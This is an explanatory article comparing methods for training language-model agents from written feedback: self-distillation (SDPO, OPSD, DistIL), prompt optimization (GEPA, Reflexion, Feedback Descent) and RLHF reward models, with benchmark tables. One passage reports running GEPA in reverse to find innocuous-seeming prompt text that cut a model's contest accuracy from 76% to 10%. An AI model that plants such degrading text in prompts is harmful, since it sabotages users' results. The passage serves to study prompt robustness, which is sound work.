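Hübotter and colleagues illustrate the difference with a request for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Qwen3-8B answers with `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Python's `range` stops just before its second number, so the function should now use `range(1, n)`. GRPO would penalize every token in the answer equally, including the function's name. Under SDPO, most tokens keep about the same probability, and the disagreement is concentrated around the `+ 1`, even though the feedback didn't contain the corrected code.

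Suppose that after `n` the model gave the plus sign a probability of 90% and the closing bracket 5%, and that the feedback changes these to 10% and 85%. The plus sign's advantage is then ln(0.10/0.90) = −2.2 and the bracket's is ln(0.85/0.05) = +2.8. SDPO raises the bracket's probability even though the agent never wrote it at that position. This could help with omissions, which Text2Grad can't mark because they have no tokens. After a critique about refund terms, the model might assign a higher probability to opening the fare conditions at step 3, and SDPO would reinforce that choice even if no attempt had made it.

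Scoring existing text takes much less time than writing new text, so each training step takes only slightly longer than in GRPO. The teacher needs to change slowly, however. When it used the student's latest weights, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down, whereas accuracy reached 49–51% with a slowly updated teacher.

### Where the original gains came from

On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 competition programming problems, SDPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 41.2%. To separate the benefit of the feedback from that of token-by-token credit, Hübotter and colleagues averaged the advantages over each attempt, so that every token in it got the same value. This version still clearly beat GRPO, though it did worse than full SDPO. The feedback therefore helped even when it wasn't used to single out the tokens behind a mistake.

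They also varied what the teacher read. These are the student's scores after 60 training steps:

| Feedback | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error report | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt by the same model | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the attempt under review | 44.5% |

Adding error reports to a successful attempt gained 5.7 points. That gain is a better measure of the written feedback's value than the full lead over GRPO, because a successful attempt doesn't explain what went wrong in other attempts. Including the failed attempt in the prompt was harmful because it made the teacher more likely to repeat the same approach.

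The method depends on how well a model can use feedback. SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size in the Qwen3 family and was slight for the smallest models. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, an older and weaker model, SDPO did worse than GRPO. Using a weighted average of the two methods' advantages, with 90% of the weight on GRPO's, helped the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 considerably but slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one.

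Hübotter and colleagues also used SDPO to search for solutions to individual problems. They picked nine that Qwen3-8B almost never solved and trained a separate copy of the model on each one. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for sampling from the unchanged model and 35.6% for a long conversation in which the model kept reading its feedback. GRPO can't help here because it provides no learning signal until the first success.

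### New problems

SDPO's coding lead came from problems used in training. In an October 2026 re-examination, Adhinarta and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B lost accuracy on new problems after SDPO training. Two other models also did worse with SDPO than with GRPO. The table shows the average change in accuracy on new problems over 200 training steps, with four runs per model.

| Model | SDPO | GRPO |
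|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −2.5 points | +3.7 points |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B | −9.9 | +2.6 |

Training for too long doesn't explain the losses. After 80 steps, about where the original experiment stopped, Qwen3-8B trained with SDPO solved 30.1% of the new problems, slightly less than before training, while the model trained with GRPO solved 33.3%. On the training problems, SDPO led at that point by 48.6% to 43.8%. Its original lead was therefore real, but it measured how well the model had learned those particular problems.

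SDPO kept 76–91% of its gain when Adhinarta and colleagues checked the same problems with hidden test cases, so the models hadn't merely learned to pass the visible ones. SDPO seems to have memorized working solutions, and it wrote fewer distinct programs for each problem than GRPO did. This criticism doesn't apply to the search experiment, where the aim was to solve the training problem itself.

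The same team also trained Qwen3-8B on four sciences and on tool use, then tested each version on new questions in all five domains.

| Trained on | SDPO, same domain | GRPO, same domain | SDPO, change elsewhere | GRPO, change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 52.5% | 51.0% | −12.8 points | +1.2 points |
| Chemistry | 77.7% | 68.9% | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials science | 73.5% | 76.2% | −7.1 | +1.2 |
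| Physics | 73.1% | 72.4% | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | 53.5% | 66.3% | +0.9 | −2.1 |

SDPO can therefore teach a model to answer new questions similar to those it trained on. The model's chemistry score rose from 41.3% to 77.7%, well above the score with GRPO. But training on any of the sciences made the model worse at other tasks. After SDPO training on physics, average accuracy in tool use fell from 57.9% to 12.5%, although the four runs varied widely.

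Hübotter and colleagues found less forgetting with SDPO than with GRPO. After training on code, the average score on four tests of instruction following, writing and general knowledge fell by 1.1 points with SDPO and 1.7 with GRPO. How much a model forgets evidently depends on what it trains on and which other abilities the researchers test.

### A solution that made no difference

On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD) is a similar method in which the teacher reads a reference solution from the dataset. The experiments used Qwen3 models, which can write a long reasoning trace before answering. This "thinking" mode was on for the teacher and off for the student. The teacher therefore had two advantages over the student, the reference solution and the thinking mode, and either could explain the improvement.

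Adhinarta and colleagues separated them by changing what the teacher read. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on three mathematics contests.

| Teacher reads | Teacher thinks, student tested with thinking | Teacher thinks, student tested without | Teacher doesn't think, student tested without |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right solution | 65.0% | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| No solution | 65.3% | 44.6% | 20.4% |
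| A solution to another problem | 65.1% | 33.2% | 19.1% |
| *Before training* | 63.1% | 19.3% | 19.3% |

Giving the teacher the right solution never clearly helped the student, and in the third column the student did much better when the teacher had no solution. The large gains appeared only when the teacher used thinking mode. The students had learned to write reasoning traces with thinking switched off, and many of their answers contained a stray marker for the end of a thinking block.

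Removing the solution did hurt performance with the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, but a solution to another problem worked about as well as the right one. The right solution gave the best average in only three of 18 combinations of models and settings, each time by less than a point. In a similar control by Lampinen and colleagues, explanations from other rooms did not help their agents. OPSD doesn't pass that test, so its gains aren't evidence that a model learns from the content of a solution.

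### A consistent push in the wrong direction

An ideal teacher would raise the probability of every successful attempt by the same factor and lower the probability of every failed one. Adhinarta and colleagues prove that training a model to match such a teacher changes its weights in the same direction as the policy gradient. They then measure whether real teachers come close to this ideal.

For each method, they computed the first update on the training problems and measured its cosine similarity to the GRPO update on the held-out problems. The similarity is 1 for updates in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. A small enough step along the method's update raises the expected reward on held-out problems if the similarity is positive and lowers it if negative.

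| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| Olmo 3 7B | +0.42 | +0.06 |

On mathematics problems, all 24 versions of OPSD tested on Qwen3 models had a negative similarity, from −0.07 to −0.21. The self-distillation updates also varied much less between runs. Their noise was at most 0.05, compared with 2 to 4 for GRPO, on a scale where 0 means no variation. Self-distillation therefore removes nearly all the noise of scalar rewards, as its supporters hoped, but it also loses the policy gradient's guarantee of pointing, on average, toward a higher reward.

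These measurements describe only the first step of training, and they don't reliably predict its result. When the teacher used thinking but wasn't given the solution, OPSD had a similarity of −0.16 on Qwen3-8B, yet it more than doubled the model's accuracy with thinking turned off. The similarity is also measured against a GRPO update, which may favor GRPO.

### Copying confidence without the evidence

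If the teacher's feedback includes a successful booking of the 9:40 flight, the teacher can choose that flight without checking the fare conditions, because the feedback already shows which choice succeeded. A student trained to match the teacher also learns to skip the check, even though it won't have such feedback when it serves its next customer. STaR's rationalization carries the same risk because the model writes its reasoning after seeing the answer.

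Kim, Luo and colleagues measured this effect in mathematics in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (March 2026). They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, increasingly informative hints on 100 problems that it solved only some of the time. They then counted how often it used ten words that tend to express doubt, including "wait", "perhaps" and "check".

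| Hint | Correct | Tokens per answer | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Answer that the model wrote after reading the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with its reasoning trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

To test whether this matters for training, they fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers, which it had written without hints in one run and with the full solution in view in the other.

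| Training data | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Before training* | 54.79% | 37.92% | 89.06% | 92.19% |
| Answers written without hints | 51.04% | 40.00% | 87.66% | 90.93% |
| Answers written with the solution in view | 20.21% | 12.71% | 57.03% | 65.52% |

Every training answer was correct, but training on the second set reduced accuracy on AIME24, a difficult math contest, by almost two thirds. Those answers were also about one-sixth as long, so the drop may have come from leaving out intermediate steps rather than expressions of doubt.

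To test doubt more directly, Kim, Luo and colleagues trained the model with GRPO but gave every doubt word an advantage of −0.5 or lower, even in successful attempts. The answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO. This is good evidence that suppressing such words causes some of the harm. The experiment doesn't fully separate expressing doubt from acting on it, because a model that rarely writes "check" may also check less.

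The same mechanism may explain why SDPO works in some domains and fails in others. The chemistry dataset has 2,400 questions of only six main types, and the coding benchmark has 131 problems. When the questions are so similar, a model can answer them without doubting itself much. The mathematics dataset has about 14,000 varied problems. When Kim, Luo and colleagues trained on at most 128 of them, SDPO learned quickly and its answers became up to eight times shorter. With 512, SDPO fell behind GRPO even on the training problems. Even with the full dataset, SDPO left the model worse at new contest problems than it had been before training, whereas GRPO kept improving as the training set grew.

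### Feedback and tasks the critics did not test

In these critical experiments, Kim, Luo and colleagues gave the teacher only solutions. Adhinarta and colleagues did the same in science, tool use and mathematics, but in their coding experiment the teacher read error reports alongside successful attempts. Neither team tested a critique that explains a mistake without giving the answer, such as the note about refund terms. This kind of critique reveals less about the answer, so it might suppress less doubt, and it might encourage the agent to check the terms, but both effects are untested.

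The critics also didn't test agents on long tasks. In the tool-use questions, the model only has to turn a request into a correct tool call, whereas a booking requires a series of dependent steps. Hübotter and colleagues also left such tasks to future work. The re-examined models all had 14 billion parameters or fewer, although SDPO's original lead grew with model size. Adhinarta and colleagues add that they studied only tasks with checkable answers and did not test newer versions of self-distillation, some of which are meant to fix the problems they found.

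### Credit for earlier steps

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* that self-distillation can make the student worse by moving it toward the teacher, even when the teacher does better than the student.

Suppose there are three possible answers, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The student chooses them 10%, 60% and 30% of the time, for an average of 0.40. The teacher chooses them 50%, 1% and 49% of the time, for an average of 0.505. SDPO's loss is most sensitive to the middle answer, which the teacher almost never gives. A small idealized step cuts the middle answer's share from 60% to 48% and raises the worthless answer's share from 30% to 38%, so the student's average falls to 0.38.

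The DistIL method weights each token by the teacher's probability instead of the ratio between the teacher's and student's probabilities. An equally small step then moves the student in a straight line toward the teacher, and the average rises to about 0.41. The improvement is guaranteed only if the steps are small, some technical assumptions hold, and the teacher is better than the student.

DistIL also changes the credit for earlier steps. SDPO compares the teacher and student at each token but doesn't account for how that token affects later ones. If the teacher and student disagree only at step 5, when the agent confirms the booking, SDPO changes only that step. DistIL also passes part of the penalty back to step 3, where the agent chose the fare that led to that booking.

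After five hours of training, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% on the four sciences with DistIL, 73.0% with SDPO and 71.1% with GRPO. In coding, DistIL led SDPO by 48.2% to 46.7%, but this comparison followed SDPO's original set-up, which tested models on the problems used in training. The researchers also trained models on 738 very hard mathematics problems with known solutions and tested them on other contests. On AIME25, DistIL beat the next-best method by 3.8 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 1.4 points with Qwen3-8B. GRPO did not improve the models, as expected when every attempt at the training problems fails.

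### Using the teacher only when every attempt fails

*I-SDPO* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses self-distillation only when every attempt in a task's group fails, which leaves GRPO with no learning signal, and uses GRPO otherwise. An agent that succeeds with probability $p$ on each of $K$ attempts therefore learns from the teacher with probability $(1-p)^K$. With 16 attempts, this is 18.5% at a 10% success rate but only 0.3% at a 30% success rate. The teacher's influence fades as the agent improves, without a preset schedule.

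On the four sciences, Qwen3-8B averaged 70.3% with this rule, 65.7% with SDPO alone and 56.7% with GRPO alone. Sending each failed attempt to the teacher, even when another attempt had succeeded, gave 66.0%. It seems better to leave groups with both successes and failures to GRPO, which can compare the two.

The 13.6-point lead over GRPO probably overstates I-SDPO's advantage. In five-hour runs by Hübotter and colleagues, GRPO averaged about 71% with the same model on the same four subjects. Training times and settings differed, but a well-tuned GRPO may do about as well as I-SDPO. The I-SDPO experiment also covers only one model and one benchmark, and its teacher reads the correct solution rather than a critique.

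*Rebellious Student* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) goes further and reverses the teacher's signal on successful attempts. Its method, RLRT, starts from GRPO and gives extra weight to tokens that the teacher, given a solution, rated less likely than the student did. These tokens include "wait", "another" and "consider", which often open a new line of reasoning. On AIME24, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model scored 15.0% with GRPO, 22.5% with RLRT and 13.3% with a method that favored the teacher's preferred tokens. The 8-billion-parameter base model scored 19.8%, 27.9% and 17.3% respectively. These results fit the finding that expressions of doubt are valuable, and suggest that a teacher's disagreement can be informative even when the student shouldn't copy the teacher.

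### Correcting for the hint

Another approach keeps the scalar reward and, like RGPO, uses part of a reference solution as a hint on problems that the model always fails. Training still has to improve performance without the hint, so Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, multiply each attempt's contribution by

$$\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_w(y\mid x,\text{hint})}$$

This ratio is low if the model was unlikely to write the attempt $y$ without the hint. Suppose the task is to prove that $|a\cdot b|\le\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert$. If the hint only suggests starting from $\lVert a-b\rVert^2\ge0$ and the model works out the rest, the ratio stays near 1 and the attempt gets almost full credit. If the hint contains the whole proof and the model copies it, the ratio is close to zero.

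If the success rate is $p$ without the hint and $q$ with it, the average ratio is $p/q$ for successes and $(1-p)/(1-q)$ for failures. A hint that raises success from 1% to 50% reduces the average credit for a success to 2% of its usual value and almost doubles the average penalty for a failure. Song and colleagues had dropped a similar correction because the probabilities of whole attempts differed too much. Off-Context GRPO applies the correction token by token and limits extreme values, which makes the correction more stable but only approximate.

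The training set was 595 problems that Qwen2.5-7B had failed in all 64 attempts. After training with the corrected method, the model averaged 31.7% on three other sets of mathematics problems, compared with 27.8% after ordinary GRPO and 30.3% after the best method that used hints without a correction. With models of 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, the corrected method beat ordinary GRPO by nearly 2 points, while some uncorrected methods did worse than ordinary GRPO. The researchers trained each of the smaller models only once per method, so those differences are less certain.

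### Coaching without a checkable answer

I-SDPO and Off-Context GRPO both need a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. For an essay or a piece of advice, the usual substitute is a language model judge, which assesses the response against a rubric and reduces its assessment to a score. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (July 2026) instead uses a language model as a coach, which writes lessons drawn from the response to guide the agent's training. The judge and the coach can use the same rubric, so the judge's score is a natural baseline for the coach's text.

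*Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (2026) trains the coach itself. A model answers a mathematics problem, the coach extracts a lesson from the answer, and the model answers again with the lesson in its prompt. The coach trained only on mathematics, but the second answers also improved in text games and on an instruction-following test. Giving useful feedback therefore seems to be partly a general skill, which a model can learn on tasks with checkable answers and then use on tasks without them. The evaluation scored only the second answers, so the improvement didn't depend on storing the lesson in the model's weights.

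## Storing lessons as text without changing the model

An agent can also keep a lesson as text without changing its weights. After the failed flight booking, it could write "check the refund terms before choosing a fare" and read that note before serving the next customer. The note becomes part of the prompt, the text that a model reads before it acts. Developers can use this approach even with models whose weights they can't change. The drawback is that the lesson affects the agent only while the note is in the prompt.

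### Reflexion

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, built an agent around a simple loop:

1. The agent attempts a task.
2. An evaluator reports the result, which may be only "success" or "failure".
3. A language model reads the attempt and the result, then writes a short reflection on what went wrong.
4. The agent tries the same task again with the reflection in its prompt.

One household task in ALFWorld was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent picked up the mug from desk 1, which also had a lamp, then went to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. It wrote in its reflection that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should have found the lamp first. On the second attempt, it went straight to desk 1 and succeeded. Over 12 rounds of retries, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks, a success rate about 22 percentage points higher than that of an agent that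 retried without reflections.

That lesson describes one room, and the agent went back to the same room. Reflexion therefore tests whether written lessons help an agent succeed when it retries a task, but not whether they help with new tasks.

On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, GPT-4 solved 80.1% with a single attempt and 91.0% with Reflexion. The agent couldn't see the benchmark's tests, so it wrote its own, ran its program on them and reflected on any failures. Shinn and colleagues then removed parts of the method on 50 hard problems in another programming language, Rust:

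| Agent runs its own tests | Agent writes reflections | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

Without reflections, the agent could see which tests had failed, but its repairs didn't raise its score. Without tests, it couldn't tell when a program was already correct, and it broke some that were. The written explanation therefore seems to help beyond the raw error messages, but only when there is a real test result to explain. The evidence is weak, since a difference of 8 points on this test is only four problems.

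### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, looks for lessons that apply to a whole type of task. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed it for systems that may contain several prompts, such as one for writing search queries and another for summarizing the results. Each round works like this:

1. GEPA picks an existing version of the system and runs it on three training examples.
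2. It records the full trace of each attempt, including the reasoning and tool calls. The evaluator adds a score and, where possible, written feedback such as a compiler error.
3. A language model reads all this, works out which instructions caused the successes and failures, and rewrites one of the prompts.
4. The system tries the same three examples with the new prompt. If the average score rises, GEPA adds the new version to its pool and scores it on a larger validation set.

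When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the version with the best average validation score.

The choice in step 1 matters because a prompt with a low average score can still contain a useful insight. Suppose prompt A handles nine of ten validation bookings but fails on the refundable ticket, and prompt B handles only the refundable ticket. GEPA keeps both because each is the best on some example, and it picks A as the starting point nine times as often as B. A later rewrite may then build on the insight in B.

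One of the test tasks, PUPA, concerns privacy. A trusted model rewrites a user's request so that a more powerful outside model can help without learning anything private. The score combines the quality of the answer with how little personal information leaks. The original prompt was two sentences long and just asked for a "privacy-preserving request". Here is how it changed:

| Candidate | Score | Main additions |
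|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.3 | None |
| 2 | 91.0 | Generalize or leave out names, dates, places and links, but keep the purpose of the request |
| 4 | 94.4 | Summarize the user's documents instead of pasting them; replace a course code with a description; say when a character is fictional |
| 5 | 94.7 | Refer to clients by their role; make dates approximate; don't quote the user's text |

Most of the improvement came from the first of these rewrites, which spelled out what counts as private. The later additions look like responses to particular failures.

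### GEPA compared with GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, using Qwen3-8B. GRPO trained a LoRA adapter for 500 steps. Each step used 12 attempts at each of four examples, or 24,000 attempts in total. The researchers tried several settings by hand and used validation scores to decide when to stop.

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
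| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (privacy) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 (contest mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| *Average* | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

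GEPA led GRPO by 6 points on average and by 19 at most, on HotpotQA. The preprint's abstract rounds this largest lead up to 20, while the version published in 2026 gives 19. The first version of the paper covered only the first four tasks in the table and reported an average lead of 10%. The two mathematics tasks lowered the average because GEPA barely won one and lost the other. GRPO's 6-point win on AIME-2025 equals about two of the contest's 30 problems, though each problem counted five times.

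The paper also reports that GEPA used up to 35 times fewer attempts than GRPO. That figure comes from IFBench and compares the 678 attempts GEPA needed to find its best prompt with all 24,000 of GRPO's. GEPA's total budget was between 3 and 13 times smaller than GRPO's, which is still a large difference. Most of GEPA's attempts were used only to score prompts on the validation set. *Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) reduced this scoring by letting promising drafts produce further drafts before any full validation.

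The table does not isolate the effect of using words instead of numbers, for two reasons. The first is that GEPA received more information than GRPO. On HotpotQA and HoVer, GEPA's feedback listed the relevant documents that the search had missed, while GRPO got only a score. GEPA's leads were by far the largest on these two tasks. On PUPA, the written feedback gave only the two parts of the score, and the lead was 5 points.

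The other reason is that GRPO hardly worked in some of these runs. It gained 1 point on HotpotQA and lost 1 on IFBench. Training all the weights instead of an adapter left a similar gap on a simplified version of HoVer, so the adapter probably isn't the cause. But 24,000 attempts may be too few.

### Scores still choose the prompts

GEPA uses scores as well as text. The scores determine whether a rewrite enters the pool, which version GEPA rewrites next and which one it returns. When Agrawal and colleagues made GEPA always rewrite the version with the best average score, its gain over the original prompts on the first four tasks fell from 12.4 points to 6.1, so about half the gain depended on how GEPA used its scores.

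In *What Should the Reflector See?*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) tested the other half of the method by changing what the rewriting model could read. Qwen3.5-9B both did the tasks and rewrote the prompts, in a search similar to GEPA's. In some runs it rewrote the prompt blind, seeing only the current prompt and a description of the task. The last column leaves out LiveBench-Math, where some of the gains were unusually large.

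| What the rewriting model reads | Drafts must first improve on three examples | Average gain, five datasets | Average gain without LiveBench-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | Yes | 8.0 points | 1.5 points |
| Failures and successes | Yes | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| No attempts | Yes | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| No attempts | No | 1.4 | 0.1 |

Reading failures helped a lot on LiveBench-Math, where accuracy rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. On the other four datasets, rewriting without seeing the failures did at least as well on average, as long as scores were used to discard bad drafts. The runs that skipped this check also tested only one draft per round instead of choosing among five. Each strategy had only one search per dataset, so small differences mean little. Still, some of what looks like learning from written feedback probably comes from trying many drafts and keeping those that score well.

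### Larger budgets, and updating both prompt and weights

Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) gave reinforcement learning far more attempts in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, again using Qwen3-8B. GEPA's first author was one of the project's leaders. On CodeIO, where the model predicts a program's output, reinforcement learning ran for 1,100 steps of 256 attempts each. This came to about 280,000 attempts, nearly 12 times as many as GRPO had in the original comparison.

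| Method | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.8% | 2.6% |
| GEPA prompt only | 30.2% | 10.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 41.4% | 19.7% |
| GEPA once, then reinforcement learning | 41.5% | 19.3% |
| GEPA and reinforcement learning in alternation | 43.7% | 22.9% |

Reinforcement learning clearly did better on both tasks. The GEPA prompt alone achieved roughly 40% of the improvement from weight updates. These aren't the original benchmarks, so the result limits the claim without overturning the earlier table. A rewritten prompt can be the better choice when attempts are scarce, but weight updates can overtake it given enough attempts.

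The best results came from alternating the two. Every six training steps, GEPA rewrites the prompts for the latest version of the model and selects several good ones for training. The model makes some of its attempts at each problem with each prompt, and the update compares all the attempts at that problem as one group. The reward then reinforces what the better prompts led the model to do.

Alternation reached the best score of reinforcement learning alone with 51% fewer attempts on both tasks, including the attempts GEPA used. It also helped on a path-finding puzzle that the untrained model almost never solved. Reinforcement learning alone made no visible progress on the puzzle for about 250 steps. Written feedback on where each path went wrong led to the first rewards after about 50 steps.

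A much stronger model, GPT-5.2, wrote the prompts in at least some of these experiments, so alternation had help that plain reinforcement learning lacked. But optimizing the prompt only once, before training, gave the same result as training alone, even when the prompt stage had as large a budget as alternation used. Tiwari and colleagues also tried a version of LANPO, which shows the model reflections on its own earlier attempts. It did slightly worse than plain reinforcement learning on both tasks.

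Prompts that get better results when used directly can be worse for training. *P^2O* (2026) searches for prompts that help a model with hard problems, then trains the model on the successes they produce. Prompts from a stronger teacher averaged 24.4% on those problems, against 16.2% for prompts the model wrote itself. Yet the model benefited more from training with its own prompts, perhaps because they led to reasoning close to what it could already do.

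### Feedback Descent

The stored text doesn't have to be an instruction. It can be anything that a model can edit, such as a program or the formula of a molecule. Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), in *Feedback Descent*, improve such texts through comparisons:

1. A language model reads the best version so far and all the feedback from earlier rounds, then writes a new version.
2. An evaluator decides which of the two is better and explains why in words.
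3. The winner becomes the best version. The explanation joins the stored feedback, whichever version won.

The researchers used this method to design molecules that bind to a protein and also resemble usable drugs. With lower docking values for stronger binding and a drug-likeness rating from 0 to 1, the score was

$$\text{score} = -\text{docking} - 10\,(1-\text{drug-likeness})$$

Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* works through an example with two molecules. The first has a docking value of −6.8 and a drug-likeness of 0.824, and scores 5.0. The second is metoprolol, an existing heart drug, which has values of −7.1 and 0.714 and scores 4.2. Judged by score alone, the first molecule is better. A breakdown of their properties is more useful because it shows that the first molecule binds more weakly, and that this is because it lacks a basic amine, a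 chemical group that lets metoprolol attach to the protein. A chemist would keep the first molecule's rigid core and add the amine.

Lee and colleagues ran the method for up to 1,000 rounds on each of six proteins. Their main scalar baseline was REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method built for this kind of problem.

| Method | Average best score |
|---|---|
| Feedback Descent | 9.91 |
| Best molecule in a database of 260,000 | 9.89 |
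| Best specialized method (Bayesian optimization) | 9.46 |
| REINVENT | 8.90 |
| Feedback Descent with "better" or "worse" only | 8.17 |
| Many samples without feedback | 8.13 |
| TextGrad | 7.89 |
| Feedback Descent with explanations from other molecules | 7.81 |

Feedback Descent also needed 3.8 times fewer docking simulations than REINVENT. When the researchers attached explanations to the wrong molecules, the method did worse than sampling without feedback, so the content of the explanations matters. Storing them seems to matter too, since TextGrad also learns from written criticism but works only from the latest molecule, and it finished well behind REINVENT.

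However, the explanations included chemical measurements and comparisons with known active compounds as well as reasons for a verdict. The model also had a description of the target protein, while REINVENT had only the score. The 1.74-point gap between full explanations and bare verdicts therefore reflects the value of the chemical information as well as the value of putting it into words. This is not a weakness in practice, since the information was available and a scalar reward could not convey it.

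Lee and colleagues also tested Feedback Descent on prompts. On the four original GEPA tasks with Qwen3-8B, it averaged 62.4, compared with 61.3 for GEPA and 51.1 for GRPO. They took the GRPO scores from the GEPA paper, so this isn't a second, independent comparison with reinforcement learning.

### Long prompts and missing notes

A stored lesson lengthens the prompt, which the model has to process in full for every request. The PUPA prompt grew from two sentences to more than 700 words by its final version. GEPA's prompts were still up to nine times shorter than those of MIPROv2, a rival method that fills prompts with worked examples.

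Reflexion, designed for models with short context limits, keeps only the latest one to three reflections, so the agent loses old lessons, even important ones, as new ones replace them. Shinn and colleagues suggest storing lessons in a database as a future improvement, but the agent would then have to retrieve the right one when it is needed. A note filed under "refundable flights" might not turn up when a customer wants to cancel a hotel room, even though the same lesson applies.

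### Wrong lessons that stay in the prompt

Reflexion doesn't check whether a reflection is true before storing it. It can also stop too early, when a wrong program passes the agent's own tests. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, about 16% of the programs that passed those tests were wrong, compared with about 1% on HumanEval. GPT-4 scored 77.1% on MBPP with Reflexion and 80.1% without it. In an online shop, the agent wrote unhelpful reflections and showed no improvement after four rounds. A weaker model, StarChat-beta, gained nothing from Reflexion on HumanEval.

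GEPA tests its lessons, but the first test is easy to pass by luck. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time with either the old prompt or the new one. On three examples, the new prompt will still score higher about 34% of the time. The validation set should catch most of these lucky passes, although a search that tries many prompts will tend to favor some that scored well on the validation set by chance.

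A lesson can also help on some examples and hurt on others. When Zhou and Cheng had the model learn from failures on GPQA science questions, the new prompt corrected 26% of the wrong answers but made 20% of the right ones wrong. Since most answers were already right, accuracy fell.

Harmless-looking text in a prompt can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find prompt additions that would lower the score without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt mentioned that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 dropped from 76% to 10%, mostly because it copied the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of filling in its answer.

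One defense is to make small changes and keep a record of the bad ones. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes SkillOpt, which maintains a document of skills and limits the size of each edit. It accepts an edit only if the score on separate examples beats the best so far, and it records rejected edits so that the model is less likely to propose them again.

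People can also read a stored lesson and delete it, which is much harder with a lesson in the weights. The final PUPA prompt shows why they should check, since its instructions for protecting privacy include a person's full name as an example of what to remove.

### Skills that instructions can't carry

Weight updates may have done so much better than a prompt on CodeIO because a model can know every rule for working out what a program will print and still make mistakes. A lesson like "Check the refund terms," by contrast, is easy to write down and follow.

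The evidence from mathematics is mixed. When Tiwari and colleagues combined prompts and weight updates on mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 47.2%, and almost all of the gain came from the weights. They suggest that their starting model followed instructions poorly, so a better one might have gained more from its prompt. GEPA, however, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score on AIME-2025 from 49.3% to 59.3% without changing its weights, so an instruction can evidently help a capable model use mathematics it has already learned.

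Lessons stored as text can still help when a developer changes models. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score across the six tasks by 9 points, compared with 12 points for prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. But a prompt can also become specific to one set of weights. On HoVer-hard, the model from the alternating method scored 21.2% with the prompt developed alongside it, 17.9% with a prompt optimized for the untrained model, and 11.6% with the original prompt.

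## Reward models that give reasons before a score

A program can check a booking against an airline's database, but it can't check whether an agent explained the fare conditions clearly or apologized tactfully. To score qualities like these, developers train a reward model to predict which outputs people would prefer, and they use its predictions as the reward. Most reward models take an output and return a number. Some newer ones write a critique first and derive the number from it. The agent never receives the critique, so the critique can help the agent only by making the number more accurate.

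### Learning a score from people's choices

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. The agent produces two outputs for the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model on many such choices. It gives each output a score $r$, and the scores predict the choice:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A-r_B))}$$

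3. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to produce outputs with high scores.

Suppose the reward model gives booking A a score of 1.5 and booking B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that 73% of people would prefer A. With a difference of 3, the prediction would be 95%. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the prediction, because it depends only on the difference. Training minimizes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the booking a person chose. With the original scores, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B.

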